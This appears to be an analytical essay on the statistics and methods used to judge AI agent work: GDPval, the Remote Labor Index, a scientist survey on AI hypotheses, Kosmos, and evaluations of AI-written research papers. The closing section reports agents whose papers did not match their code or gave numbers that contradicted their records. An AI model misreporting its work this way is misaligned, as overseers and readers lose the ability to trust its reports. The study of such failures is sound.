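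Presentation also affected the verdicts. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 did especially well on formatting and slide layout, while GPT-5 did especially well on accuracy, and Claude scored higher overall. When OpenAI told GPT-5 to check its work and look at images of its pages before submitting, its win rate rose by five points. Clients care about presentation too, so its influence on the verdicts isn't necessarily a flaw. But a GDPval score measures which deliverable professionals preferred, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean the work was more correct.

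### What 71% agreement means

Patwardhan and colleagues report 71% agreement between experts and 66% between experts and their automated grader. Neither number is the share of identical verdicts. An appendix gives each verdict a score of 1 if the model's deliverable won, 0 if the human's did and 0.5 for a tie, and then defines

agreement = average of (1 − |first score − second score|)

When one expert calls a tie and another picks a winner, that therefore counts as half an agreement. Exact agreement between experts was at most 71%, and was lower if they ever split this way. A grader could get at least 50% by calling every comparison a tie, without looking at the work.

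The figures also include chance agreement. GPT-4o won 12.5% of its comparisons, and two graders who each picked it at random at that rate would agree 0.125² + 0.875² ≈ 78% of the time, ignoring ties. At GPT-5's win rate of 39%, they would agree 52% of the time. GDPval reports that agreement was highest for the weakest models, and attributes this partly to their outputs being easy to distinguish from human work. That is plausible, but some of the higher agreement comes from the higher rate of chance agreement for those models.

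Averaging this chance figure over the four OpenAI models whose win rates appear in the cost analysis gives about 61%. This baseline is rough because the agreement figures also cover models from other companies. It suggests that experts agreed with each other about ten percentage points more often than chance, and with the automated grader about five points more often than chance. The paper describes the grader as "only 5% below" the experts, but those five points could be half of the agreement that comes from reading the work rather than from chance.

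The paper does not report Cohen's kappa or Krippendorff's alpha, on the grounds that they are less directly applicable to ordered scores. This isn't a strong reason, because alpha can handle ordered scores and weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses, as OpenAI's formula does. With 71% agreement observed and 61% expected by chance, weighted kappa would be about 0.25.

Careful experts could still disagree, because they were weighing style and relevance as well as accuracy, and two good lawyers can prefer different memos. In a follow-up, other experts from the same occupations reviewed cases where the human deliverable had beaten GPT-5's. They thought GPT-5's version was better in 23% of their ratings, and acceptable but weaker than the human's in nearly half. They rated it bad or catastrophic in about 29%, including about 3% where they rated it catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously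 wrong. So a model that loses 60% of its comparisons may still produce usable work much more than 40% of the time.

The automated grader runs on GPT-5, and it agreed with experts less often about the output of strong OpenAI models, which fits earlier evidence that models favour their own writing. It also couldn't reliably grade 12 of the 220 tasks, including some that needed the internet or a programming language other than Python. The agreement figures exclude those 12 tasks. OpenAI made the grader public but still recommends human experts.

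### Which work the tasks stand for

GDPval selected its occupations by a fixed rule that anyone could repeat, but its tasks came from experts who wrote up work they remembered and considered suitable. No task had a known probability of selection, so the results do not strictly generalize to a whole occupation. Experts rated the 220 tasks 4.5 out of 5 for representativeness, but a set of typical tasks can still omit most of a job. By the paper's count, the 220 tasks cover 26 of O\*NET's 41 work activities and 208 of 1,470 more specific tasks.

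GDPval deliberately leaves out physical work and tasks that depend on personal data, proprietary software, extensive unwritten know-how or communication with other people. It may include a social worker's report, but not the conversation with the family. The requests are also more clearly specified than most real ones, so the scores cover only work that somebody has already defined. Graders rated 89% of the requests as well specified, and GPT-5 did worse when OpenAI cut the prompts to 42% of their length, removing hints such as where to find a figure in the files.

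GDPval avoids the heavy tilt towards programming that Wang and colleagues found in other agent benchmarks. Software developer is the only one of its 44 occupations that O\*NET classifies under computing and mathematics. If anything, GDPval has too few tasks in that field. *Joules-to-GDP* (Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues, 2026) is a study of how much economic value AI produces per unit of energy. It weights each sector by its GDP and each occupation by its employment within the sector. The table compares some of these weights with each category's share of GDPval tasks.

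| Category | Occupations in GDPval | Share of tasks | GDP-based weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 8 | 18.2% | 20.2% |
| Management | 7 | 15.9% | 19.7% |
| Business and finance | 6 | 13.6% | 12.4% |
| Office and administrative support | 5 | 11.4% | 13.9% |
| Arts, design and media | 5 | 11.4% | 7.1% |
| Computing and mathematics | 1 | 2.3% | 3.2% |
| Legal | 1 | 2.3% | 1.5% |

At this level the differences are modest, so reweighting would probably change an overall score less than adding the excluded work would. The weights cover only the nine sectors and 44 occupations that GDPval selected, so they cannot make GDPval representative of the whole economy. Results for single fields remain very imprecise because each occupation has five tasks. For GLM 5.2, an openly available model from Z.ai, the study's 95% interval for legal work runs from 20% to 100%.

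### From 47.6% to 74%

Claude Opus 4.1 came first in the 2025 results, with graders rating 47.6% of its deliverables as good as or better than the human expert's. In the next sentence, Patwardhan and colleagues state that models matched or outperformed the experts in "just over half the tasks". Both could be true if the second statement counts tasks instead of deliverables, or counts a task when any of the models did well on it. The second statement could also be a slip, since Claude's deliverables lost just over half the time. They don't explain the difference, and only the 47.6% figure is clearly defined.

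Those scores are now out of date. The 2026 poster reports a top score of roughly 74% wins and ties against industry experts. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, a review for the research group Epoch AI, Brand and Burnham (2026) attribute that score to GPT-5.2 Pro, with 60% wins and 14% ties. They list the method as expert judgment but note that nobody has stated how many judges graded each output in the later rounds. The figure dates from February 2026 at the latest, and OpenAI has since released stronger models, including GPT-6 Astra.

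Other results use the GDPval name but involve no human grading. Artificial Analysis runs a version called GDPval-AA on the public tasks, in which Google's Gemini 3 Pro compares the outputs of two AI models. According to Brand and Burnham, it doesn't use the human deliverables. It can therefore rank models against each other but can't show how they compare with professionals.

Zeinali and colleagues used a different Google model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and did keep the human deliverables. Experts checked 32 of its verdicts and agreed with 23 (72%), but with so few comparisons the true rate could be anywhere from about 55% to 85%. The 72% is also not comparable with OpenAI's 66%, because this check counted wins and ties as one category and gave no half marks.

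Their study also found that a model's score depends on whether the experts it is compared with used AI. They collected a second set of deliverables from experts who had used Claude, and GLM 5.2 matched or beat these about half as often as it did the deliverables from experts working alone. The automated judge made these comparisons, so the exact drop is uncertain. But more and more professionals work with AI, and a win rate against unaided experts overstates how well a model compares with them.

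### The Remote Labor Index: judging as a client would

GDPval's graders belong to the occupation whose work they judge. In *Remote Labor Index*, a paper from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) instead asked evaluators to judge work as a reasonable client would. They describe the evaluators as "trained workers and subject experts", but don't say how many were in each group and report no rule for matching evaluators to trades.

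The researchers hired 358 freelancers through Upwork and bought samples of their past work for an average of $41 each. After adding some projects from other sources and cleaning the set, they had 240 projects, including architectural plans, product animations, music and browser games. Each has the client's brief, the input files and the professional's deliverable. The average project took a person 29 hours, about four times OpenAI's estimate for GDPval tasks.

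These projects are more real than GDPval's because someone paid for most of them, but they are not a random sample of freelance work. They cover 23 of Upwork's 64 categories. The researchers left out team projects, work that needs contact with the client, most legal work, and anything that evaluators couldn't view in a web browser. They also excluded content writing and related categories on the grounds that AI could already do many of those projects. That exclusion makes sense for a test meant to stay difficult, but it lowers the score. Because the projects were selected in these ways, a 2.5% success rate on the index does not mean that AI could do 2.5% of remote work.

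Each evaluator read the brief, looked at the professional's deliverable, and then decided whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as the commissioned work. Training materials told evaluators to ignore any flaw in the AI's version that the professional's deliverable also had, and to stop as soon as they found a flaw that made the work unusable. Three evaluators judged each project, and the majority decided. Each judgment took 11.4 minutes on average, so evaluating one model takes about 137 hours, compared with at least 2,000 for GDPval.

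The reported 94.4% agreement isn't directly comparable to GDPval's 71%. The best agent in 2025 succeeded on only 2.5% of projects, so evaluators would agree very often by chance. If each evaluator passed 3% of deliverables at random, they would agree 94.2% of the time, and the observed 94.4% would mean a kappa of about 0.04. If each passed 5%, kappa would be about 0.41. The paper doesn't publish the individual pass rates, so the 94.4% could reflect reasonable agreement or almost none beyond chance.

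Its comparisons between two AI deliverables are more informative because the outcome was less predictable. Evaluators chose the first, the second or neither, and agreed 56.9% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. They had opposite preferences in only 5.9% of cases.

The researchers also reviewed every deliverable that evaluators had passed, and two of them judged a random 50 projects again and found none that evaluators had wrongly failed. From this they calculated, with 95% confidence, that the rate of wrong failures is below 5.8%. This supports the general finding that agents rarely succeed, but it doesn't confirm the exact score, since 5.8% is more than twice the 2.5% that the best agent achieved.

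Scores have risen quickly. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives 15.8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5, all from human evaluators. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* and Clark's newsletter *Import AI 464* (2026), which dates the result to July, both give 16.1% for Fable 5. The two figures may use different sets of projects, since 38 successes out of all 240 would be 15.8%, and 37 out of the 230 that the researchers keep private would be 16.1%. Better models account for only part of the rise. The newer agents also had up to 24 hours per project, more software, and a second AI that criticised drafts before submission.

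The Center for AI Safety tried to replace the human evaluators with an AI agent that opened the files and judged them as a client would. The researchers tuned it until its pass rate on four older agents matched the human rate of 3.3%. On newer models, its pass rates were far too high. It passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's deliverables, compared with 6.3% for human evaluators, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.3%. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order. An automated grader that matches human pass rates on older models may therefore be useless for estimating how often newer ones succeed, and only new human evaluations would reveal the error.

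### When a careful client is enough

In 2025, people without specialist knowledge could spot most failures on the Remote Labor Index. Evaluators found incomplete work in 36% of AI deliverables and corrupted files in 18%. Some videos were eight seconds long instead of the eight minutes specified in the brief.

The evaluators also had the professional's deliverable beside the AI's, which gave them some of the specialist's knowledge. A person who has never designed a floor plan can see that only one version follows the client's sketch, or that only one includes a lighting plan. Without the professional's version, they might not know that a lighting plan should be there.

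The method suits the index partly because the researchers chose projects whose output evaluators could judge by looking or listening. Brand and Burnham point out that this is why the index leans towards multimedia. What the client sees or hears is most of what matters in an advertisement or a sound effect. But a client who could tell whether a tax memo was right would have had less reason to hire a tax lawyer. Asking whether a reasonable client would accept the memo therefore only tests whether it looks convincing, and lay readers in Shekar and colleagues' study found inaccurate medical answers about as convincing as doctors' answers.

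Even in visual work, better agents leave fewer mistakes that a client would notice. The Center for AI Safety describes a bathroom design in which GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture from an image generator, but the 3D model was crude and untextured. A client could catch this only by opening the 3D file. In another project, Fable 5 redesigned an engagement ring. The result looked much better than earlier attempts, but the reviewers considered the rounding of the prongs that hold the stone low-effort and unprofessional. Many ring buyers would not have noticed. Mazeika and colleagues predicted that evaluators would need more time and experience as the deliverables improved.

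Graders can also fall between a general client and someone from the exact occupation. In *UpBench*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested agents on 322 simple Upwork jobs and had experienced freelancers grade the results against written criteria. They describe the graders as matched to the domain but sorted them into just two groups, one that covers software, engineering and data science and another that includes accounting, sales, translation and writing. If the matching went no further, an accountant could have graded a translation from a language they don't speak.

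For a mixed set of outputs, clients could grade first and fail anything with an obvious defect, which would save specialists a lot of time. Specialists would still need to check the work that clients accept, because any errors only a specialist can see would remain in it. Mazeika and colleagues rechecked every pass themselves, but a jeweller or an architect might have failed some of the same work.

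## A survey of 6,749 scientists who judged AI ideas drawn from their own papers

GDPval sent each task to someone in the right occupation. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, matched outputs to judges much more closely. They had AI models propose hypotheses based on scientific preprints (papers posted online before journal review), then asked an author of each preprint to rate the hypotheses derived from it. The author already knows the question and related work, so nobody has to decide which expert is close enough to the topic.

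The best test of a hypothesis would be to carry out the research. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) explains that evaluators use ratings instead because research takes too much time and money to test every idea a model can produce.

### From a preprint to five hypotheses

Bao and colleagues collected 121,640 preprints posted after 2023. About 68% were in biology, 20% in medicine, 9% in social science and 3% in chemistry. From each preprint, OpenAI's o3-mini extracted the authors' hypotheses, the factual background and the puzzle the paper tried to solve. One puzzle was why loans to groups, in which every member is liable if one defaults, are repaid at higher rates than loans to similar individuals. The paper's hypothesis was that group members monitor and pressure each other.

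The models that proposed new hypotheses received only the background and the puzzle. To avoid revealing the human hypothesis, the researchers discarded any background or puzzle containing a sentence too close to it in meaning. They set the similarity cutoff so that it caught 95% of 20,000 reworded hypotheses.

The survey used 26 models: 19 ordinary chat models, five reasoning models and two "deep research" agents that search the web. Most of the ideas therefore came from chat or reasoning models rather than agents, and all 26 models are now well behind the best ones.

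Each scientist received five hypotheses, with at least two from chat models and at least two from the reasoning models and agents. Within those limits, the researchers picked the hypotheses that differed most in meaning. This made the ideas easier to tell apart, but it made the sample unrepresentative of what the models wrote. An idea that many models repeated was less likely to be picked than an unusual one, and nobody knows by how much, so weights can't correct for it.

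The scientists scored each hypothesis from 1 to 9 on novelty, on feasibility (whether someone could design an experiment to test it) and on the probability that it was true. They also rated how likely they were to pursue it in a new paper, which Bao and colleagues call adoption. The survey labelled the hypotheses as AI-generated and included no human-written ones. The ratings can therefore show which AI ideas scientists prefer, but not how those ideas compare with human ones.

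Before rating ideas, participants had to pass a three-question comprehension test. One question asked whether it is more likely that regular exercise reduces the risk of heart disease or that drinking two litres of soda a day improves older people's memory. The test would stop someone who was clicking at random, but it can't show that two scientists mean the same thing by a rating of 6.

Bao and colleagues report that their quality checks excluded 22.1% of responses. For example, they removed people who gave identical ratings throughout in under two minutes and people who had largely forgotten their own paper. But 6,749 scientists took part and 5,259 supplied the ratings, which is also a drop of 22.1%. The figure therefore seems to include people who quit partway through, some of them before the comprehension test.

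The researchers also report that 99.7% of surveyed scientists confirmed the background and puzzle extracted from their papers. They counted three of the survey's four answers as confirmation, including "OK with some deviations", and excluded only "They are hallucinations". So the extraction was rarely useless, but 99.7% overstates how often it was accurate.

### What a 5% response rate leaves open

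Bao and colleagues invited 112,101 scientists. About 6% took part, and 4.7% supplied usable ratings, for a total of 25,139 sets. The researchers call the participants representative and offer three checks as evidence.

The first compares topics. Preprint platforms ask authors to choose a subtopic, such as neuroscience or organic chemistry. The respondents' spread across the 117 subtopics closely matched that of the full collection, with a correlation of 0.98. Sizeable gaps are still possible, because the correlation depends mostly on large topics being large in both lists. For example, cardiovascular medicine made up 11.4% of the medical preprints but 7.8% of the medical respondents. The percentages are calculated within each of the four fields, so they can't show whether biologists were more willing to respond than social scientists.

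The researchers also compared respondents with the people who never replied and found no evidence of differences in career length, publications, citations or the share of a person's papers that involved AI.

Finally, they estimated each scientist's probability of responding from these characteristics and gave more weight to answers from the types of scientist who seldom responded. This barely changed the main findings. For example, the estimated effect of seniority on adoption went from −0.161 to −0.157.

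Together, the checks make it unlikely that the respondents were mostly junior researchers or came mostly from a few topics. The reweighting adds little to the other two checks, however, because respondents already resembled non-respondents on the characteristics used to calculate the weights. Most weights must therefore have been too close to 1 to change the results much.

The larger worry is that participants may have differed from other invited scientists in a way nobody measured, most obviously in their attitude to AI. Bao and colleagues revised their invitation after some scientists sent hostile replies and others sent praise, and the final version asked for views from across that range. Either group could have been more willing than average to fill in the survey. The share of a scientist's papers that involve AI is a poor substitute for their attitude, because it was close to zero for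 many participants and didn't predict whether they wanted to pursue the ideas.

Because so few scientists responded, a small difference in willingness to respond can have a large effect on the results. Suppose half of all the invited scientists would like a typical AI idea. If 5.7% of them responded, compared with 3.7% of everyone else, the overall response rate would still be 4.7%, but 61% of the respondents would like the idea. The survey would then overstate the share who like it by 11 percentage points. The usual margin of error for 5,259 people, about ±1.4 points, does not account for this error.

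Comparisons between ideas rated by the same person are more reliable, because someone who dislikes AI may rate all five hypotheses lower, but this does not affect which they prefer. The survey is therefore better evidence about what scientists look for in an AI idea than about how much they like AI ideas overall.

Sending hypotheses to a preprint's own authors also makes non-response a bigger problem than in GDPval. If an accountant declines to grade a GDPval task, another accountant can do it. Here, when the invited author doesn't answer, the hypotheses from that preprint usually go unjudged and are missing from the sample of assessed outputs.

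### The fields that were left out

Bao and colleagues excluded arXiv, the largest preprint platform for physics, mathematics and computer science, partly because 73% of its papers were in computing and mathematical fields, where much of the work involves building or proving something rather than testing a hypothesis. Language models are also trained on much of arXiv, so they might have repeated the authors' answers instead of proposing their own. This risk looked much lower for the other platforms. The researchers compared 8,000 preprints from those platforms with a sample of training text and found only four matching paragraphs, all false alarms.

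These reasons are sensible, but the resulting sample excludes the computing and mathematical work that dominates agent benchmarks, along with most of physics. Biology supplied two-thirds of the preprints, so the results for all scientists combined mostly describe biology. The social science preprints are heavily weighted towards psychology. Social and cognitive psychology account for about 38% of them, while economics accounts for less than 2%.

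### What closeness to the topic did to the verdicts

An author knows the topic unusually well but also has a stake in it. To look for bias, Bao and colleagues measured how similar each AI hypothesis was to the author's own, on a scale where 1 means identical in meaning. They then compared the five hypotheses each scientist had rated.

A hypothesis that was 0.1 closer to the author's own scored about 0.34 points higher on probability and 0.23 higher on feasibility, but 0.32 lower on novelty. These differences aren't necessarily bias, because an author who has spent two years finding support for a hypothesis has good reason to consider a similar one likely but not new.

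The adoption ratings are more suspect, because even among hypotheses with the same scores for novelty, feasibility and probability, authors preferred the ones closer to their own. An increase of 0.1 in similarity raised adoption by about 0.13 points, as much as an extra 0.4 points on probability. Bao and colleagues compare coefficients in different units when they call similarity the strongest single driver of adoption, since a full point of similarity is nearly the whole distance between unrelated and identical. The preference may also be practical, because scientists already have the equipment and data for ideas close to their current work. Separating practical reasons from vanity would take an experiment that varied how close the judge was to the topic.

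Probability mattered most for adoption. An extra point of probability raised adoption by 0.31, compared with 0.13 for feasibility and 0.12 for novelty. The preference for probable ideas was slightly stronger in biology and medicine than in social science.

Senior scientists rated the quality of the ideas about the same as junior scientists did, but were less willing to pursue them. On average, the most cited scientists scored adoption 0.16 points lower than the least cited did. Most of this gap came from social science, where it was 0.51 points, compared with 0.12 in medicine, 0.07 in chemistry and 0.06 in biology. Bao and colleagues conclude that senior scientists are more sceptical in every field, though the effect is small outside social science.

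A survey that asks experts whether an output is correct can get different answers from one that asks whether they would use it. In this study, only the answers to the second question depended on who was answering.

Social scientists also rated the AI hypotheses lower than other scientists did on novelty, feasibility and probability. Bao and colleagues suggest that models do worse in fields where experts hold competing theories and there is no consensus to imitate. That may be right, but social scientists could also be stricter raters. The survey results can't separate these explanations, because nobody rated hypotheses from outside their own paper's topic. The same problem affects any comparison between fields when each field has its own judges.

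### How automated graders compared

The researchers gave three models the same scoring instructions as the scientists: Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI's o4-mini Deep Research. No model's scores correlated above 0.35 with the scientists' scores on any of the three qualities. At that level, an automated grader would reduce the number of expert grades needed by only about 12%. Showing the models the author's own hypotheses usually helped a little. The models' scores also mostly stayed in the upper middle of the scale, even when the researchers told them to use 1s and 9s.

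Bao and colleagues then trained Qwen3-14B, an openly available model, to grade hypotheses, using pairs that the same scientist had rated differently. They tested graders on 5,000 pairs held back from training. The table shows how often some of these graders picked the hypothesis that the scientist had scored higher.

| Grader | Novelty | Feasibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, scoring each idea separately | 30% | 36% | 43% |
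| o4-mini Deep Research, scoring each idea separately | 43% | 41% | 55% |
| o4-mini Deep Research, choosing between the two | 61% | 59% | 61% |
| Trained model for biology | 69% | 62% | 67% |
| Trained model for social science | 64% | 62% | 67% |

Random guessing would score 50%. Some of the prompted models did worse because they often gave both hypotheses similar or identical scores, and a tie can't match the judgment of a scientist who preferred one hypothesis.

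The advantage of training depends on the comparison. The biology model leads o4-mini by 26 points on novelty when o4-mini scores each idea separately. The lead is 8 points on novelty and 3 on feasibility when o4-mini chooses directly between two ideas. Bao and colleagues discount the direct choices because they changed when the researchers swapped the order of the ideas or reworded the question. Averaging over both orders might reduce this defect. Each trained model was also tested only on pairs from its own field, so the rows do not cover exactly the same pairs.

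Training a grader for each field requires enough ratings from that field. With identical training settings, a grader trained only on chemistry, the field with the fewest preprints, scored 48% on feasibility, slightly worse than guessing. A general grader trained on all four fields scored 59% on the same chemistry pairs. An evaluation that covers dozens of fields would probably include many that, like chemistry, have too few expert ratings to train their own grader.

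The trained grader may also have learned the judges' biases. Authors tended to rate ideas similar to their own hypotheses as more probable and less novel, and the grader's input included those hypotheses. The grader could therefore predict some of the ratings by measuring similarity, without assessing whether an idea is sound.

### The missing second opinion

The survey normally collected only one scientist's verdict on each hypothesis, so it was not designed to measure how far scientists agree. This makes the graders' results hard to interpret. A grader that scores 67% is poor if two co-authors of a preprint would agree on 90% of pairs, but about as good as a person if they would agree on 65%.

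Bao and colleagues used peer review at academic conferences as a substitute. They collected reviews of 26,731 papers submitted to 46 conferences and compared pairs of papers within each conference. For each pair, they checked whether the paper that scored higher with the first reviewers also scored higher with the second reviewers. Across random choices of reviewer, leaving out ties, it did 61% of the time.

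The 61% is probably lower than the agreement between two people who each read both papers. The two papers usually have different "first reviewers", so one comparison can involve four people. If one of them is unusually strict, their score can reverse the result. In the survey, the same scientist scored both hypotheses, so differences in strictness cancel out. Bao and colleagues acknowledge this and treat 61% as a minimum that a reliable grader should exceed.

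The reviewers also had a different task from the scientists. They read complete papers, with methods and results, and gave each an overall score, whereas the scientists rated hypotheses of one to three sentences on separate qualities. Most of the conferences were in computer science, which the survey left out. A score above 61% therefore doesn't show that a grader judges biology hypotheses as consistently as a second biologist would.

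The same yardstick makes the prompted models look less weak than the paper suggests. If review scores follow a normal distribution, the chance that two reviewers rank a pair of papers the same way depends on the correlation r between their scores:

chance of agreement = 1/2 + arcsin(r) / π

An agreement of 61% corresponds to r ≈ 0.34, almost the same as the best prompted model's correlation of 0.35 with the scientists. The tasks are too different for this to show that the model is as good as a human reviewer. A second scientist's correlation might be close to 0.35 or far above it, and we can't tell which from the survey. Sending some of the hypotheses to two coauthors on the same preprint would have measured this directly.

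### Three minutes an idea

The survey took 15 minutes on average, including the consent page, the practice questions and a summary of the author's paper. That leaves less than three minutes for each hypothesis. All 25,139 sets of ratings took roughly 1,300 expert hours, less than GDPval needed to evaluate a single model.

Judging was this fast because the scientists had almost nothing to check. The instructions defined a probable hypothesis as one that sounds believable given existing knowledge or internal logic, and added that it "should be intuitive". A judge can offer little more than an informed guess about a short, untested idea.

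Checking the claims in a finished agent output takes time. Suppose an agent analysed loan records and concluded that peer pressure explains the higher repayment of group loans. An economist would have to find out whether the borrowers were comparable, whether the code handled missed payments correctly, and whether the cited studies exist and support the claims. An author who had proposed the same explanation might give it a high probability score within three minutes, even if the analysis was worthless. The preference for familiar ideas could also lead authors to check a report less carefully when it confirms what they already believe.

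Finding enough willing authors would also be harder. Fewer than one in 20 scientists provided usable ratings when asked for 15 minutes of their time, and presumably even fewer would give several hours unless they were paid. Many outputs also have no suitable author to ask, since a tax memo or a sales forecast isn't based on one person's paper. Authors could still help when an agent's report relies on their published study, since they can probably tell within minutes whether the report describes their findings correctly.

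## Kosmos: checking sampled statements from long research reports

A research report contains far more to check than the short hypotheses in Bao and colleagues' survey. Kosmos, a research agent that Edison Scientific introduced in November 2025, takes a dataset and a goal from a scientist, works for up to 12 hours, and writes up its findings. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) report in *Kosmos* that an average run carries out 166 data analyses and 36 literature searches, writes 42,000 lines of code, and reads 1,500 papers.

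To estimate how long a person would need to do the work of a Kosmos run, the team allowed two hours per analysis and 15 minutes per paper. This comes to 332 hours for the analyses and 375 for the papers, 707 in total, or about four months of full-time work. Rechecking a whole run would presumably take about as long, so the team had scientists check a sample of statements.

### How scientists checked 102 statements

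The team took 102 statements from three Kosmos reports and sorted them into three classes. A data analysis statement gives a result from the dataset, such as a correlation between two chemicals. A literature statement describes published findings, and an interpretation statement draws a conclusion from the results.

Every statement in a Kosmos report links to the code or paper behind it, but the evaluators had to ignore these links. They read the report for context, then analysed the dataset themselves or searched the literature for evidence. This takes longer than reading Kosmos's code but is better at exposing mistakes, because someone who follows existing code can easily accept its errors. One evaluator could not reproduce a strong correlation Kosmos had reported, and concluded that it had mixed up values from different mice. The drawback is that nobody tested whether the linked papers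 and code supported the statements.

| Class of statement | Supported | Accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% | 74% to 92% |
| Literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1% | 64% to 92% |
| Interpretation | 11 of 19 | 57.9% | 36% to 77% |
| All | 81 of 102 | 79.4% | 71% to 86% |

The counts are inferred from the four published percentages and are the only whole numbers that fit them all and add up to 102. The intervals use Wilson's formula, which suits small samples. They are still too narrow because errors probably cluster within a report, where statements share a dataset and often a chain of analysis.

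The sample included only 19 interpretation statements, so Kosmos's true accuracy on such statements could be anywhere from just over a third to more than three quarters. It is probably lower than its accuracy on data analysis, since chance alone would produce a gap this large only about 2% of the time if the statements were independent.

Evaluators also judged the classes by different standards. For an interpretation, they had to assume that the underlying results were correct and judge only whether the interpretation followed from them, so an interpretation of a wrong result could pass. If a conclusion depends on one data analysis statement and one interpretation, and errors in the two are independent, the chance that both are sound is 0.855 × 0.579 ≈ 0.50, well below the overall figure of 79.4%.

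### What happened to "unsure" verdicts

Evaluators could initially mark a statement "supported", "refuted" or "unsure". The team then reviewed every "unsure" to see whether the evaluator couldn't do the analysis or the statement was unclear or incomplete. In the second case, the team clarified the statement or supplied the missing information, then asked the evaluator for a definite verdict. Mitchener and colleagues don't explain what happened to statements that evaluators couldn't analyse, or how many verdicts began as "unsure".

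Clarifying a statement makes sense if the aim is to check whether Kosmos did the analysis correctly, but readers of the report see the original wording. If ten of the 81 supported statements had needed clarification, only 71 of 102 (70%) would have been supported as written.

Forcing a choice can also make Kosmos look worse. In one published example, Kosmos interpreted a shift in the brain fats of cooled mice as possibly protective. The relevant share of fats was 31.0% in cooled mice, 30.0% in mice kept warm and 30.6% in untreated mice. The evaluator marked the interpretation "refuted", but explained that there wasn't enough information to decide. The instructions also defined a literature statement as refuted if the literature does not support it, which is a weaker standard than showing it to be false. Some of the 21 refuted statements may therefore be true.

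The paper doesn't say how many evaluators assessed each statement or how often they agreed. It calls the evaluators independent, but its contributions list credits several coauthors with "scientific evaluation of Kosmos output" and doesn't say whether this included the accuracy check.

### Why three reports don't represent the rest

Mitchener and colleagues call the three reports representative but don't explain how they chose them. The instructions to evaluators mention a random sample of statements, but the statements all came from these three reports, so the results apply only to them.

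Kosmos reports could easily vary. Collaborators got the best results from clearly labelled, well-formatted data, which many users won't have. Kosmos can also make different discoveries when run twice on the same data, and its direction depends on how the user words the goal. Developers may improve a report before anyone evaluates it. For a project on Alzheimer's disease, the team ran Kosmos for 35 cycles but preferred the discoveries from cycle 8. They rewrote their titles and summaries by hand, then had Kosmos produce a final report from them. It is unclear whether that report was one of the three evaluated.

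Three reports would be too few even if the team had drawn them at random. If one report in five were badly wrong, a random sample of three would include no bad ones about 51% of the time (0.8³). Checking more statements from the same three reports would not change that chance.

### How accurate statements can lead to a false conclusion

A random sample of statements gives a minor detail the same chance of selection as the main finding. Each discovery that Kosmos writes up contains about 25 claims, so at 79.4% accuracy about five would be wrong. The discovery might still hold if all five were side remarks. But if the conclusion depends on a claim that is wrong, it is unsupported even if the other 24 are correct.

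A conclusion can also be unsupported when all the results behind it are right. In the study of cooled mice, Kosmos compared the levels of chemicals in their brains with the levels in other mice. Its estimates for the 15 most affected chemicals were almost identical to those of the human researchers who had collected the data. It concluded, as they had, that the cooled brains were recycling nucleotides, the building blocks of DNA and RNA. But Kosmos also ruled out the possibility that the brains were making new nucleotides. The dataset couldn't settle this, because it recorded how much of each chemical was present at one moment, not how fast the brain was producing it. An evaluator who checked only the measurements would have missed this problem, which Mitchener and colleagues acknowledge.

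### Asking authors to judge the whole paper

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) had experts judge complete papers. They found two AI research papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading conference, but not made public. They gave an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central question of each paper, six days, $3,000 of model use and separate funds for computing. An author of each original paper then reviewed the agent's attempt as they would a conference submission. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation.

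The authors scored the two attempts 2 ("reject") and 1 ("strong reject") out of 6. The agents had searched the literature, fixed faults in their computing setup, run hundreds of experiments and supplied code to reproduce every result. Kirgis and colleagues found no evidence in the logs that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results. Both papers might therefore have scored well on a check of individual statements.

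The second paper shows what such a check could miss. The agent studied how to detect when a model for analysing tables receives data unlike the data it started with. It tried several signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and argued that no such signal could. Viet Nguyen, an author of the original paper, called this inference "a huge leap". Each failed test may have been real, but a handful of failures can't show that every possible signal would fail.

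An author who has spent months on a question can notice this kind of error quickly, but is not a neutral judge. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they were also coauthors of the evaluation. They might have preferred their own approach, as the scientists in Bao and colleagues' survey preferred ideas close to their own hypotheses. Blind reviewers wouldn't necessarily be more reliable. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the committees disagreed on whether to accept about a quarter of them.

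The larger limitation is that there are only two cases, because each review took days. Even if the two cases were a random sample of research questions, both failing would be compatible with a success rate as high as 78%.

### Into the Unknown: 135 papers and no passes

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, assessed far more papers by having experts set the criteria and an AI model do the grading. Ten scientists, nearly all with ties to US national laboratories, proposed follow-ups to 15 papers in fields such as plasma physics and quantum computing, and stated what a successful follow-up would have to achieve. An AI model turned their answers into rubrics, which the scientists corrected. Nine agents attempted each follow-up, producing 135 submissions.

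A submission was valid only if it met every criterion for honesty, completeness and scientific success, and none did. The automated grader failed 114 of the 135 on honesty, most often because the paper didn't match the code or because it reported numbers that contradicted the records.

The results look much better when criteria are counted individually. GPT-6 Astra, the best of the nine agents, met 97.8% of the honesty criteria and 83.6% of the others, but none of its 15 papers was acceptable, because none met every criterion. The 83.6% is close to Kosmos's 79.4%, although the Kosmos figure counts statements rather than criteria.

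The requirement to meet every criterion is also strict. In 128 submissions, required files or records, such as a dated plan written before the experiments, were missing or inadequate. A scientist might accept a good paper without such a plan. But 83 submissions also missed the scientific targets, so inadequate paperwork explains only part of the result. When the researchers required only 90% of the criteria for scientific success, GPT-6 Astra passed on 4 of its 15 papers.

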